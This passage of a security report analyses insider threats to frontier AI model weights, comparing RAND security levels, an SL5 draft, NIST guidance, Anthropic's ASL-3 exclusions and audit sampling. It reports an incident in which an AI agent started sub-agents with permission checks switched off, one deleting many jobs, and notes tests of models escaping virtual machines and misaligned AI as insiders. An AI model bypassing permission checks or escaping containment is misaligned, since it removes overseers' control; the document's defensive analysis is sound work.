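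| Logs | Record of all sensitive actions | Continual review by people and software | Hardware protection | As SL4 |
| Independent security layers | Not specified | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The host and firmware rows required the most interpretation because none of the headings in RAND's lists mentions a hypervisor or a baseboard management controller (BMC). A comparison with a reference copy, for instance, could include or omit a BMC's firmware. Two developers could therefore claim the same level even if one protects these two layers considerably better than the other.

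### A hypervisor administrator at SL3

Suppose a developer keeps its weights on dedicated servers, and its researchers use the weights only through a narrow interface that never returns them. Two people approve each permission, staff review the logs daily, and a scanner compares every server's software with a reference copy. Six engineers administer the hypervisor, and one of them reads the weights from a server's memory during approved maintenance.

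The researchers' interface doesn't restrict someone who works through a maintenance session instead. The scanner finds nothing because she hasn't changed any software. The log shows the session, but whoever approved it didn't know what else she would do in it. Confidential computing would normally stop her, but RAND doesn't require it until SL4.

This system seems to satisfy RAND's list of measures for SL3, but it is doubtful that it fits the definition, because an SL3 system should be able to stop insiders and RAND tells developers at this level to assume that an attacker may have unexpected access.

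If the second security layer is a strict limit on outgoing traffic run by another team, the engineer might be able to read the weights but not send them out over the network. If her own team can change that limit, the two layers aren't independent of her. A developer with two layers should therefore check whether any one administrator can defeat both, although RAND's headings don't phrase the test that way.

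I think the definition should decide such cases. RAND describes its lists as estimated minimum requirements and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. If a developer meets every item but six people can still copy the weights unnoticed, the weights aren't protected against insiders.

RAND left confidential computing until SL4 because it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024, though the experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was an important next step. The newer measurements on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips weaken that reason. It would now make sense to require confidential computing at SL3 for developers that already have suitable chips.

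### RAND's detailed controls for SL3

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) specifies 262 controls for this level. RAND adapted them from SP 800-53, the NIST catalogue that also contains the reference-monitor control discussed at the start. They address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. A developer should be able to introduce the controls in stages within six to 12 months.

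In 2024, RAND judged eight of its 38 attack vectors likely infeasible for every attacker up to the SL3 class. That leaves 30, so the new controls probably cover much the same attacks as the original level, unless RAND has changed the list.

Detailed controls are easier to check than a heading such as "insider threat program". A developer that already follows SP 800-53 can also reuse much of its work. But the number of completed controls is a poor measure of protection. If a developer had implemented 261 of the 262 and the missing one restricted host administrators, the weights might be as exposed to those administrators as before. RAND similarly warned in 2024 that extra investment against one category of attack doesn't make up for gaps in another.

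In six to 12 months, a developer can reassign permissions, separate its log servers and change how administrators log in, but it would have trouble replacing thousands of accelerators that lack confidential computing. A developer with such accelerators would need to rely for a while on having fewer host administrators, supervised sessions and output limits that those administrators can't change.

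### The first draft of an SL5 standard

The task force that Thiergart co-leads wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues published their draft in March 2026 and focused on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. They thank contributors including OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) and Anthropic's deputy CISO, though neither necessarily endorses the whole draft.

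Their imagined attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 people, years of time, a budget of up to $1 billion, and access that a state has built up over decades. They mainly have in mind a company whose AI systems do nearly all of its AI research. Such a company might earn more by using its best model internally than by selling access to it, so it could accept restrictions that would ruin a public chatbot.

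The whole SL5 network has no connection to outside networks. Thiergart and colleagues place the weights inside it, in separate areas called Weight Enclaves, each within a single facility. Training, use of the model and research that needs direct access to the weights take place in the enclaves, where only tested and signed code can run. Other research runs elsewhere on the SL5 network. A physical limit on each enclave's outgoing bandwidth should prevent theft even if every other protection fails.

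Under these requirements, the hypervisor administrator in the earlier example couldn't read the accelerators' memory from the host. She couldn't run her own program on them, because it wouldn't be signed, and the bandwidth limit would make sending out a terabyte impractically slow. She might still find a way to run approved software for an unapproved purpose, which is one reason to have rules about people as well.

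Because of the bandwidth limit, larger transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted physical media, so infrastructure staff have the new job of carrying drives of weights between buildings. As with stolen drives, this is fairly safe if the carriers can't get the key. But carrying drives is very inconvenient for training one model at several sites, which normally requires constant exchange of data. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training may be infeasible, and they ask for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could be safe enough.

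### Who clears the people and approves the building

The SL5 draft requires dual authorization for critical operations on the protected models. All SL5 network hardware, and every place where people can use it, must be in a protected area called a Red Zone. Anyone without the highest of five internal clearances needs an escort to enter, and even people with that clearance work under two-person integrity, so that nobody is alone with the equipment. This is important for technicians and electricians, who would probably never be on an access list for the model.

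The five clearances are the developer's substitute for government clearances. Checks range from basic screening to verified interviews with the candidate and their references. At the higher levels, the developer also monitors people more intensively and restricts what they may do after leaving. Thiergart and colleagues call this the closest a private company can feasibly get to government vetting.

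They doubt that private vetting is enough, though they leave the question open, and suggest that companies may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers. Their doubt seems justified, since Snowden, Schulte and Teixeira all passed government vetting. Better information about candidates would help companies exclude foreign agents, but they can't use it to predict which trustworthy employees will be angry or in debt three years later. Companies need the two-person rule to guard against that risk.

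The draft borrows much of its physical protection from US government standards for rooms that hold classified intelligence, but it has the company's own chief security officer, or a site security manager, accredit the facility. The company also decides which of its models are powerful enough to need SL5 and runs the program that clears the staff.

That arrangement is understandable in a private standard, since no government body currently has the job. It protects reasonably well against a foreign spy, because the company and its security chief both want to keep spies out. It is much weaker against the executives in the coup scenarios, who might be the security chief's employers and could press for a favorable decision or leave a secret model off the list. The NSA reported unfinished reforms as complete, which suggests the arrangement could fail even without bad intentions.

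Thiergart and colleagues also count misaligned AI systems, those that act against their developer's intentions, as a distinct kind of insider threat. They expect defences against hostile states to help against these systems too, but leave specific measures to a later version. As AI agents take over administering clusters, developers may have to apply their limits on infrastructure-level insiders to those agents as well as to people.

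### Whether SL5 is possible now

RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was not currently possible. That statement is easier to reconcile than it seems with RAND's 2026 design for secure inference data centers, which RAND describes as SL5 facilities that could be built today with proven technologies.

The 2024 judgment was about what a developer could buy and connect to the internet. The newer design gives up most flexibility and runs only finished models. Its designers also propose to verify the connections between its separate parts mathematically. Because the software is fixed, an administrator can change far fewer things. The design doesn't help a company that wants hundreds of researchers to retrain a model every week, and that situation is closer to what Thiergart and colleagues are trying to protect.

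"Can be built today" also means that the components exist. RAND recommends that interested organizations start with detailed design and prototypes, so the design still needs testing, including by people who try to defeat it from inside. Until then, it supports at most the claim that an operator willing to accept severe restrictions could make a useful frontier service much harder for its own staff to steal.

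### Standards written for ordinary data centers

Most developers will start from existing security standards. The Foundation for American Innovation examined several of the most widely used, including SP 800-53 and the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, and concluded that none was designed for training frontier AI models. It found that many of their controls still apply, but the standards were written for a different kind of building and pattern of traffic.

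Ordinary security equipment monitors data entering and leaving a data center, but most data in a training cluster moves internally between accelerators, often in volumes too large to inspect. The foundation also found that the standards assume some inspection points that don't exist in the networks between accelerators. A company could therefore buy all the usual monitoring equipment and still see little of what happens where the weights are.

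The foundation also identified the management systems as a gap. BMCs, firmware updates and job scheduling can each affect many machines, so a compromise there can spread across a cluster. An administrator of the system that updates every server's firmware therefore poses a greater risk than an administrator of one server, and a list of people with "administrator access" should distinguish between them.

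The foundation also recommends treating the places that hold checkpoints as high-privilege systems with strong access controls. Training software regularly saves the state of an unfinished model so that a crash doesn't waste weeks of work, and each of these checkpoints is a portable copy of the model. A 90-day run that saved one every hour would produce 2,160 copies. The software might keep only a few, but a storage administrator would need just one, preferably from near the end of the run, to steal the model.

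The foundation's analysis covers the simplest case, in which one organization owns a data center and uses all of it for training. The foundation acknowledges that rented machines, shared machines and public services would add more gaps. This is a significant limit because OpenAI and Anthropic rent so much computing power.

The foundation proposes an overlay, a set of additions and changes to SP 800-53 for AI training clusters. RAND's SL3 controls and the SL5 draft also build on SP 800-53, so the field seems to be settling on a common format. An overlay would be a natural place to require the reference monitor that NIST's standard baselines omit.

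NIST's data center draft, by Guo and Tomlinson, only lays the groundwork for later guidelines, and private companies can use it voluntarily. It covers access, management, computation and storage, but leaves the site perimeter, the building, and the control of power and cooling to a separate project. It therefore omits much of what this report treats as the lowest layers. Its discussion of virtual machines is mainly about attackers who break out of one to reach the host, whereas a hypervisor administrator already has access to the host.

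The NIST draft may not stay voluntary. The law firm Wiley Rein points out in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that other NIST publications, including SP 800-53, have become requirements in government contracts. The firm adds that the draft divides responsibility among the data center's operator, its tenants and the model's owner, but emphasizes the operator most. That would suit a developer that rents its machines, as long as the developer can check whether the operator has done the work.

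### How many people, and at what cost

The experts RAND interviewed in 2024 disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to weights. Some insisted that a model can't be secure unless the number is very small, perhaps in the low tens. Others thought such a reduction unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile. RAND's compromise is to give more people a restricted interface that lets them work with the model but not copy it.

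Developers' counts of how many people can access model weights, and experts' limits on that number, are hard to interpret unless they specify whether administrators are included. A developer might have 20 researchers with permission to read the weights and another 40 administrators who could obtain them through storage, hosts or keys. It could truthfully report 20 authorized users, and a rule limiting authorized users to 20 wouldn't affect the administrators.

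Running the lower layers also takes a minimum number of people. One post staffed around the clock needs 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. A two-person rule doubles this to 8.4. If separate teams run storage, keys, hosts and log servers in this way, they need about 34 people, before allowing for holidays and illness. On-call rotas and automation can reduce the number, but a target in the low tens leaves little room for researchers unless confidential computing or encryption removes some of these administrators from the count.

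It may be more useful to ask how many people must cooperate to steal the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being willing to steal them. The table gives the chance that a group contains enough willing people.

| People with access | One person can act alone | Two people must cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
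| 20 | 2.0% | 0.02% |

On these assumptions, a two-person rule for 100 people reduces the risk more than cutting the group to 20 and letting each of them act alone. The advantage could be larger in practice, because two willing thieves have to find each other, which is dangerous to attempt at work. It could also be much smaller, because a thief may deceive an honest colleague, as Snowden did. The calculation supports the experts who want to restrict what each person can do, but cutting the group from 100 people to 20 also helps a lot in both columns.

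The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2, and disagreed about details at SL3. At SL4 and SL5, the most controversial measures were those likely to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. A few experts held views that are hard to reconcile, ranging from the view that SL3 would stop every attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder the best-resourced states.

Limits on output were particularly contentious. Supporters considered them extremely useful and compatible with legitimate work, while critics thought they were ineffective and very harmful to that work. Some of the disagreement may come from different ideas of what the system is for, since the strict limits calculated earlier suit internal testing of a model much better than research on its weights. Guo and Tomlinson take a middle position and mention limits on incoming and outgoing data as an option for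 some high-security data centers.

### What the experts would do first

For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society what the field should work on next. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first for importance, and better sharing of information about threats and incidents ranked second. Confidential computing ranked fourth, protocols for auditing AI companies seventh, and a tamper-proof hardware module for model weights eighth.

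The ranking by cost-effectiveness is quite different. An online collection of security resources came first, specifications for testing by skilled attackers second, and plans for responding to incidents third. Neither confidential computing nor the hardware module made the top six. The experts apparently see protection against host administrators as important but expensive, which fits RAND's decision to put so much of it at SL4. The newer speed measurements mainly show how fast confidential computing runs, not how much it costs a developer to redesign its software and buy suitable hardware.

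The paper proposes better vetting for people with access to sensitive AI systems, but does not list it among its ten most important priorities. This is a little surprising given the doubts in the SL5 draft. The experts may have considered vetting less urgent, or may have expected technical limits to achieve more for the same effort.

Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and audits to AI developers. They disclose that several recommendations could increase demand for the company's services, and that its staff helped design the interviews and workshop. RAND had independent reviewers check for bias with this in mind. Still, a different group of experts might not have ranked testing specifications and audits so highly.

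These sources also share contributors. Vijay Bolina, former security chief of Google DeepMind, and Phil Venables, formerly of Google Cloud, contributed to RAND's 2024 report, the SL5 draft and the priorities paper. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav co-wrote both the 2024 report and the priorities paper. Some overlap is unavoidable because few people know this subject well, but when the three works agree on confidential computing or stricter access, they aren't three independent opinions.

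## What AI developers say they protect against

Expert standards describe what a developer should do, but outsiders depend largely on the developer's own publications to learn what it actually does. Some of these publications bind the company more firmly than others. A commitment is a promise about what the company will do, while a company that only describes its current controls can change them at any time. Many security documents also contain aims, which a company hopes to reach by some date and may miss without breaking a promise.

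Anthropic's record is fairly easy to follow because the company keeps old versions of its safety policy and goals online. Its statements from October 2024 to October 2026, which include commitments, descriptions and aims, show how its treatment of insiders changed.

### Whom Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels. It has applied the third, ASL-3, to its most capable models since it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. ASL-3 is supposed to make a model "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Despite the similar name, RAND's SL3 belongs to a separate scale. RAND expects an SL3 system to stop insiders, whereas ASL-3 covers only some of them.

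According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the level is meant to protect against activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organizations, corporate spies, "basic insiders" and untargeted attacks by state-sponsored groups. It excludes states that target Anthropic specifically, "sophisticated insiders" and insiders whom a state has compromised.

Anthropic distinguishes "basic" from "sophisticated" insiders by their access rather than their skill. A basic insider has no access to systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has permanent access to these systems or can request temporary access.

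The definition gives clear answers for some of the people who work with the lower layers, but not for all of them:

| Person | Access | Treatment under ASL-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer on an unrelated product | None, and can't request any | Covered |
| Researcher who can ask to use the weights for a day | Time-limited | Excluded |
| Anthropic's own host or hypervisor administrator | Permanent | Excluded |
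| Storage administrator who holds only encrypted files | Permanent, but without the key | Unclear, because storing weights may not count as processing them |
| Repair technician without a login | Physical only | Unclear |
| Hypervisor administrator at a cloud provider | Permanent, but with another employer | Excluded if "insider" includes a provider's staff; otherwise unclear |

In a February 2026 inventory of its models, Anthropic listed Claude Opus 4.6 as available directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Administrators at all of these companies may therefore work on machines that hold its weights.

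Anthropic's 2025 policy lists "internal employees" among the groups it covers and defines the two kinds of insider in a footnote to that phrase, which suggests that both kinds are Anthropic's own staff. A cloud provider's administrator would then be an outsider. She might count as a corporate spy, whom ASL-3 covers, if her employer told her to steal the weights, but none of the categories fits her well if she acted for herself.

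Anthropic requires companies that host its models to have equivalent controls, including role-based access, audit logs, approval of access to model deployments, and "insider threat protections". This is the closest the 2025 report comes to a commitment about a provider's administrators. But "insider threat protections" could mean anything from background checks to confidential computing, and only the contracts would show which.

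### How the exclusion grew

Until May 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out these levels, explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On paper, a host administrator who stole the weights for her own purposes was in scope. On May 14, version 2.2 extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic (2026) calls this "a minor revision" in its history of the policy.

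Later that month, the company released its first model under ASL-3. A suspicious reader could conclude that Anthropic weakened the standard just before it had to meet it. A more charitable explanation is that the company realized it couldn't promise to stop people with legitimate access to the weights and preferred to admit it. Both could be true. But "minor" is a poor description of a change that removed nearly all of the company's own infrastructure-level insiders from the attackers it promised to stop.

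Anthropic's reasons for its exclusions have also changed. The 2025 policy left out the most capable states, and about ten other groups with similar resources, because Anthropic expected tests to confirm that the model wouldn't add much to the harm they could do. That argument makes some sense for weapons, the policy's main concern, but not for a few executives who want a frontier model to themselves, since they would gain a great deal from it.

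In a February 2026 report on the risks of its models, Anthropic wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders and nation-state attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved." The company was thus acknowledging a gap in its defences, whereas it had earlier presented the exclusion as harmless.

That same month, Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3. Anthropic explained that the original version relied on if-then commitments to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain capability. Earlier versions also listed the controls that ASL-3 required. Anthropic found those lists "overly rigid" and dropped them, but it kept ASL-3 as a description of what its safeguards "aim to be", and still excluded the same insiders from the threats they cover.

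In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals, Anthropic still promises that its protections will be at least as rigorous as those it had in February 2026. It adds that it can't assure any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers. The promise does little to protect against a host administrator, because the February 2026 protections weren't meant to stop one.

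### Two approvers and standing access

Anthropic's best-known control on weights is a two-person rule, which it described in 2025. An employee who needs access to the weights authenticates with a physical security key and writes a justification, and a second person must approve the request at that moment. The permission expires automatically.

Anyone who can make such a request is a sophisticated insider by Anthropic's definition, and therefore outside the scope of ASL-3. The rule is consistent with that scope, since a company can do more than it promises and the rule also stops an outsider who has stolen one employee's account, which is the benefit Anthropic emphasizes. But having the rule doesn't mean Anthropic claims that insiders can't get around it. An administrator whose account already has access to the machines makes no request that anyone could refuse.

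The number of people with such standing access therefore matters at least as much as the approval procedure. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan to remove persistent, high-privilege access to weights and to give researchers tools that don't need direct access to them. On August 31, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data.

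The two documents are worded differently, and the later one covers more systems, but some permanent access seems to have remained for well over a year after the plan to remove it. Some of it may be unavoidable, because the service that runs a model has to read the weights and somebody has to maintain the hosts. Anthropic gave no numbers, so the reduction could be from 500 accounts to 450 or from 500 to 20. The before and after figures are worth having because the NSA had trouble documenting its own reduction.

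### Ten controls and one host administrator

In February 2026, Anthropic listed ten notable controls that protect its weights. They are worth comparing with the powers of a host administrator who has a valid account and company laptop and works from an approved location.

Half of these controls do very little against an insider. Hardware security keys and hourly re-authentication stop someone who has stolen a password or a login session, but an insider can authenticate again whenever the system asks. Limiting access to authorized devices and approved networks doesn't stop her either, because she already uses both. A list of permitted programs blocks malware on employees' devices, but she doesn't need malware. Network segmentation keeps intruders from moving between systems, but her job may already give her access to the most sensitive one.

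The other four could hinder her: limits on outgoing data, the two-person rule, restrictions on where people can store weights, and central monitoring for unusual activity. Their value depends on whether she can change them or work beneath them. For example, storage restrictions enforced by the cloud provider should stop an Anthropic administrator but may not stop one of the provider's engineers.

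The list doesn't include confidential computing, firmware verification or recordings of administrators' sessions, but it is only a selection. Anthropic had already introduced more than 100 new controls for ASL-3 in 2025, and some of the unpublished ones may cover these layers.

The limits on outgoing data are the most unusual of the ten. In 2025, Anthropic called them preliminary and experimental, but expected them eventually to be so low that a thief who had broken through the other defences would find it very difficult to copy the weights before somebody noticed. By February 2026, Anthropic claimed only that the limits made the theft of multi-terabyte weights "more time-consuming and detectable", which is more modest and probably more accurate.

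Nobody outside Anthropic can check how close it is to its goal without knowing the rate. A two-terabyte model contains 16 trillion bits, so the total flow to places a thief can reach must stay below about 6 Mbit/s for copying to take at least 30 days. If Anthropic followed RAND's advice to plan for a copy ten times smaller, the limit would be about 0.6 Mbit/s. Anthropic's actual limits probably differ between systems, and the fastest connection a thief can use determines how safe the weights are.

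### The hardening effort of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its security. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic said it did this because its newest models had become attractive to well-resourced attackers and it was adding infrastructure faster than it could secure it.

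Some of the results concern the layers beneath the application. Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, so each outgoing connection needs permission. This restricts where data can go, while the bandwidth limits restrict how fast it can leave. The company also expanded "host-level observability", which should show unexpected activity on its machines as it happens. This may reveal misuse by a host administrator, provided that the records go to someone else and the administrator can't switch the collection off.

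Anthropic is also testing its hypervisor layer by telling unreleased models to try to break out of their virtual machines. It wants to contain its own AI systems after incidents in which models with reduced safeguards gained access to real computers during outside tests. The escape tests show whether something inside a virtual machine can get out to the host, but not whether an administrator on the host can look in, since that doesn't require breaking through anything.

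Anthropic's monitoring also appears to have had gaps. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes an incident from the company's report that took place on a cluster with very sensitive resources. An employee whose AI use Anthropic didn't log gave an AI agent an open-ended task. The agent started other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People noticed only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record that could confirm this.

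Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. According to ai.rud.is, its later review of logged activity still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters. An insider who wanted to run a model quietly would presumably look for a cluster where some use isn't reviewed, and might take more care not to delete anything.

### Data centers and firmware become goals

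The 2025 safeguards report discusses physical security mainly in relation to offices. Anthropic mentioned intruders who steal devices or plant surveillance equipment, and it listed guest management and secure destruction of media among its defences. This focus is understandable because Anthropic rented most of its computing power, and the owners of the data centers controlled physical access to them.

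On October 19, 2026, Anthropic added data-center physical security and "platform security" to its roadmap. It said both matter more as it builds its own data centers and uses more "bare-metal" servers, which run without a cloud provider's hypervisor. Platform security usually means protecting firmware, start-up checks and the hardware they rely on.

With its own buildings and bare-metal servers, Anthropic can choose who administers the machines and require the firmware checks it wants. But its staff and contractors will take over some of the work that a cloud provider's engineers did. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections do not cover threats from its host administrators, so the group they leave out will probably grow as the data centers open.

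The two additions are aims on a list of security improvements, and Anthropic wants to complete "a strong majority" of the list by July 1, 2027. If the list had 50 items and the company completed 40, it could claim success even if the other ten all concerned firmware and data centers.

Anthropic has changed its mind about isolated networks as well. In May 2026, it doubted they would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes of its main research systems under extreme security rules to see how much the rules slowed people down, and it planned to run finished models in isolated environments "in the near future". The prototypes didn't focus on equally strict physical security, which is an important part of the problem because a technician could still carry out a drive.

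Anthropic's "eyes on everything" goal is the most relevant to detecting off-books jobs. By January 1, 2027, the company aims to have central records of all its critical AI development activities and to use AI to search them for worrying behavior by insiders, both human and AI. This would be a real improvement on scattered logs, but somebody would still have to compare the records with an independent source, such as power readings.

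Anthropic has also started signing all of its internal token traffic, the text that passes to and from its models. A prototype checks that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. This could expose someone who secretly replaced an approved model with an altered one. It probably wouldn't expose a secret second copy whose answers never entered the signed traffic.

### Descriptions from OpenAI and Google

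OpenAI's 2024 post on its research clusters describes the controls the company used at the time, including approvals and limits on outgoing traffic. A reader in late 2026 should treat the post as a historical record until OpenAI confirms that the same controls are still in place. This year, OpenAI disclosed that its monitoring had missed some training and inference runs, a gap in coverage that the 2024 post could not have revealed.

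Google's overview of its infrastructure, also from 2024, covers much lower layers of the stack, including firmware, racks and individual drives. Google's threat scenarios include someone with legitimate access to the data-center floor, and it's unclear whether ASL-3 covers such a person.

The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic. Google designs its own servers and has run its own data centers for decades, so it has more to describe. Google's overview is also about its infrastructure in general, so it isn't a promise that a particular Gemini model is safe from the people who maintain the servers. Anthropic also offers models through Google's cloud, so some of Google's protections may cover Anthropic's weights even though Anthropic doesn't mention them.

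### How to read silence

A company that doesn't mention a layer may have left it unprotected. It may also protect the layer but keep this secret, or the cloud provider may be responsible for it. Or the company may include the layer under a broad phrase, as Anthropic perhaps did in 2025 when it required "integrity verification" from the companies that host its models.

In its 2025 report, Anthropic listed encryption among its network security measures but didn't explain who holds the keys. Any company that encrypts its weights needs a way to store and release keys, so Anthropic presumably has one, but outsiders can't tell whether a key administrator acting alone could release a key to an unapproved machine.

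A developer that had put all its weights under confidential computing would probably want to advertise it, because doing so would impress customers and governments while revealing little to attackers. It would have no such reason to announce that it had secured its BMC passwords. Silence about confidential computing should therefore count as somewhat stronger evidence that the protection is missing than silence about BMC security, though the evidence is weak in both cases.

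Redactions can also hide weaknesses in controls that a company does name. The August 2026 Risk Report again lists ten controls, and ai.rud.is points out that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying the six. A caveat on the two-person rule, if there is one, might cover only a few old accounts or exempt everyone who administers a host.

### The case for secrecy, and a reply

Anthropic withholds parts of its roadmap to protect intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about its current defenses. If a company published that it hadn't yet secured the management controllers in one data center, a foreign intelligence service would know which building to target and which technicians to bribe. An accurate list of strong controls would also help an attacker rule out routes that won't work.

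The usual reply is that a company can disclose what a control covers without disclosing how it is configured. It could tell the public whether its two-person rule applies to host administrators, whether a cloud provider's staff can read weights in memory, and whether anyone compares running jobs with an independent record. None of these answers would include a password, a network address or a product name. They would show which insiders the company tries to stop, but attackers would still have to find a way in.

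Openness works best when the answer is yes. A company that has to answer no shows people who recruit insiders where to look, so openness does the most harm where protection is weakest. That is a good reason to give a company time to fix a gap before disclosing it, or to let an independent examiner see the details and publish a conclusion. It is a weaker reason for permanent silence, because the public would then never hear about the gaps that take longest to fix.

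Anthropic's conduct supports the reply. It publicly excludes sophisticated insiders from ASL-3, so foreign intelligence services can already read that it doesn't promise to stop an administrator with access to the weights. Anthropic evidently decided that the public's interest in knowing this outweighed the help to attackers. Saying which layers the exclusion affects would be a fairly small further step.

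Secrecy also protects less against insiders than against outsiders. Anthropic shares the unredacted roadmap with all of its full-time employees, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company. An employee who wants to misuse the lower layers can therefore read about planned improvements to them that are hidden from customers, lawmakers and the public. The redactions still hide the details from a cloud provider's staff and from anyone trying to recruit an employee, but that employee could pass them on.

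### Estimates of where developers stand

In a talk in May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3. She thought a few very advanced ones might have started on parts of SL4, and that some were at a much lower level. She noted that developers' levels aren't publicly stated anywhere.

She is better placed than most people to judge, because her task force has around 40 members from across the industry. But she didn't name the companies or explain how she scored them, and she gave the estimate in a talk urging developers and governments to invest more in security. The estimate is also well over a year old and predates Anthropic's 2026 effort.

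If she was right, some developers were at a level of security that isn't designed to stop insiders, since RAND excludes insiders from SL2. Anthropic's ASL-3 is hard to place on the same scale. Anthropic promises less protection against insiders under ASL-3 than RAND's SL3 calls for, but ASL-3 also limits outgoing data, and RAND doesn't require hardware limits of that kind until SL4. A developer can be at different levels for different threats, which may be why Thiergart gave a range.

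Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report states, according to ai.rud.is, that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, can currently defend against sophisticated insiders and the most capable nation-state attackers. Anthropic can't know its competitors' defences in detail, and it looks better if they haven't solved the problem either. But companies rarely volunteer weaknesses in their own security, so its claim about itself is quite credible.

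The same document gives reasons to expect the problem to get harder. Anthropic is adding computing power from providers whose security varies in maturity. It also thinks stealing weights will become more attractive as the company makes its models harder to misuse through ordinary accounts.

### Which layers the companies name

The table rates Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report and its ten controls of February 2026. "Stated" means the company names a control on the people who work at that layer, and "partly stated" means it names a related measure. The last two columns give examples of later or other statements, and a dash there is not a rating.

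| Layer | Anthropic, 2025 report and ten controls | Anthropic, other statements in 2026 | OpenAI and Google, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Stated: two-person rule, hardware keys, central monitoring | Fewer accounts with standing access | OpenAI: designated approvers. Google: two-person rule |
| Orchestration | Partly stated: security review of infrastructure changes | More tightly isolated workloads; goal of central activity records | – |
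| Storage and backups | Partly stated: limits on where people can store weights | – | OpenAI: several approvals for stored weights. Google: tracking of drives |
| Key management | Not stated | – | – |
| Hypervisor and host | Not stated | Host-level observability; tests of virtual machines | Google: credentials only for machines running approved software |
| Firmware and BMC | Not stated | Goal for platform security | Google: firmware checks by its own chip |
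| Hardware and building | Partly stated: office security, destruction of media | Goal for data-center physical security | Google: enclosed racks, time-limited entry |

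## What audits, certifications and laws check

To check a developer's security claims, customers can ask for a report by an independent auditor. Illinois will require large AI developers to hire such an auditor every year from 2028. An audit helps assess access beneath the software controls only if the auditor examined the machines that hold the model weights and the people who run those machines. The developer has considerable influence over what the auditor examines.

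### SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP

For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines the controls of a company that provides a service to others. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria, which cover security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. The company describes the system it wants examined, lists its controls, and chooses which subjects besides security to include. In a Type I report, the auditor judges the design of the controls on a single date. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period. OpenAI's latest Type II report covers the year to June 30, 2026, and every subject except processing integrity, according to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*.

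The criteria are broad, and the auditor mostly tests the controls that the company has listed, such as a rule that two people approve each login to a host. If the list omits baseboard management controllers (BMCs), one auditor might object, while another might accept that a general rule on administrator access covers them.

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An organization decides which activities to include, assesses their risks and chooses controls. It then writes a "statement of applicability" explaining which of the standard's reference controls it uses and why it leaves others out. A certification body checks that this management system exists and works. The certificate is good evidence that someone regularly reviews the risks within the chosen scope, but weak evidence that any particular protection, such as firmware verification, is strong.

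FedRAMP, the US government's program for authorizing cloud services that federal agencies use, doesn't let a provider drop a required control because it's inconvenient. It sorts services into low, moderate and high impact, with stricter requirements at each level, according to the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025). Providers must keep scanning for vulnerabilities after authorization, and the government can suspend or withdraw the authorization. But it applies to the service that agencies buy, and a developer has no obvious reason to include a research cluster that no agency uses.

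### What 25 approvals prove

Auditors often test a sample of cases instead of all of them. The AICPA's SOC 2 guidance covers this practice (Tysiac, *AICPA issues FAQs on SOC 2, SOC 3 engagements*).

Suppose a cloud provider requires a colleague's approval for every administrator session on a host. Its engineers open 2,000 sessions in a year, and the auditor picks 25 at random and asks for the approval of each. The chance that the sample contains no unapproved session is roughly

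*(share of sessions with approval)²⁵*

| Unapproved sessions among 2,000 | Chance that the sample misses them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8% |
| 20 | 78% |
| 200 | 7% |

A sample with no violations is fairly good evidence that engineers don't routinely ignore the rule, but almost no evidence about whether one engineer broke it once. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 20 unapproved sessions, the auditor would have to check about 280 sessions.

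The list the auditor samples from matters more than the size of the sample. If the auditor samples approved requests, every one has an approval and the test can't fail. To find a session that bypassed the process, the auditor has to start from login records, preferably copies on another team's log server, and look for the matching approvals.

Even a check of all 2,000 sessions would test only the approvals. The hypervisor administrator in the earlier example would pass, because a colleague had approved her session and her reading of the memory probably left no log entry.

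### One hypervisor and two reports

A developer that rents servers depends on controls that the server provider operates. In a SOC 2 examination, the developer's managers can choose whether the auditor also examines the relevant provider controls (the inclusive method) or leaves them out (the carve-out method), according to an AICPA comparison on the US Department of Labor's website (2022).

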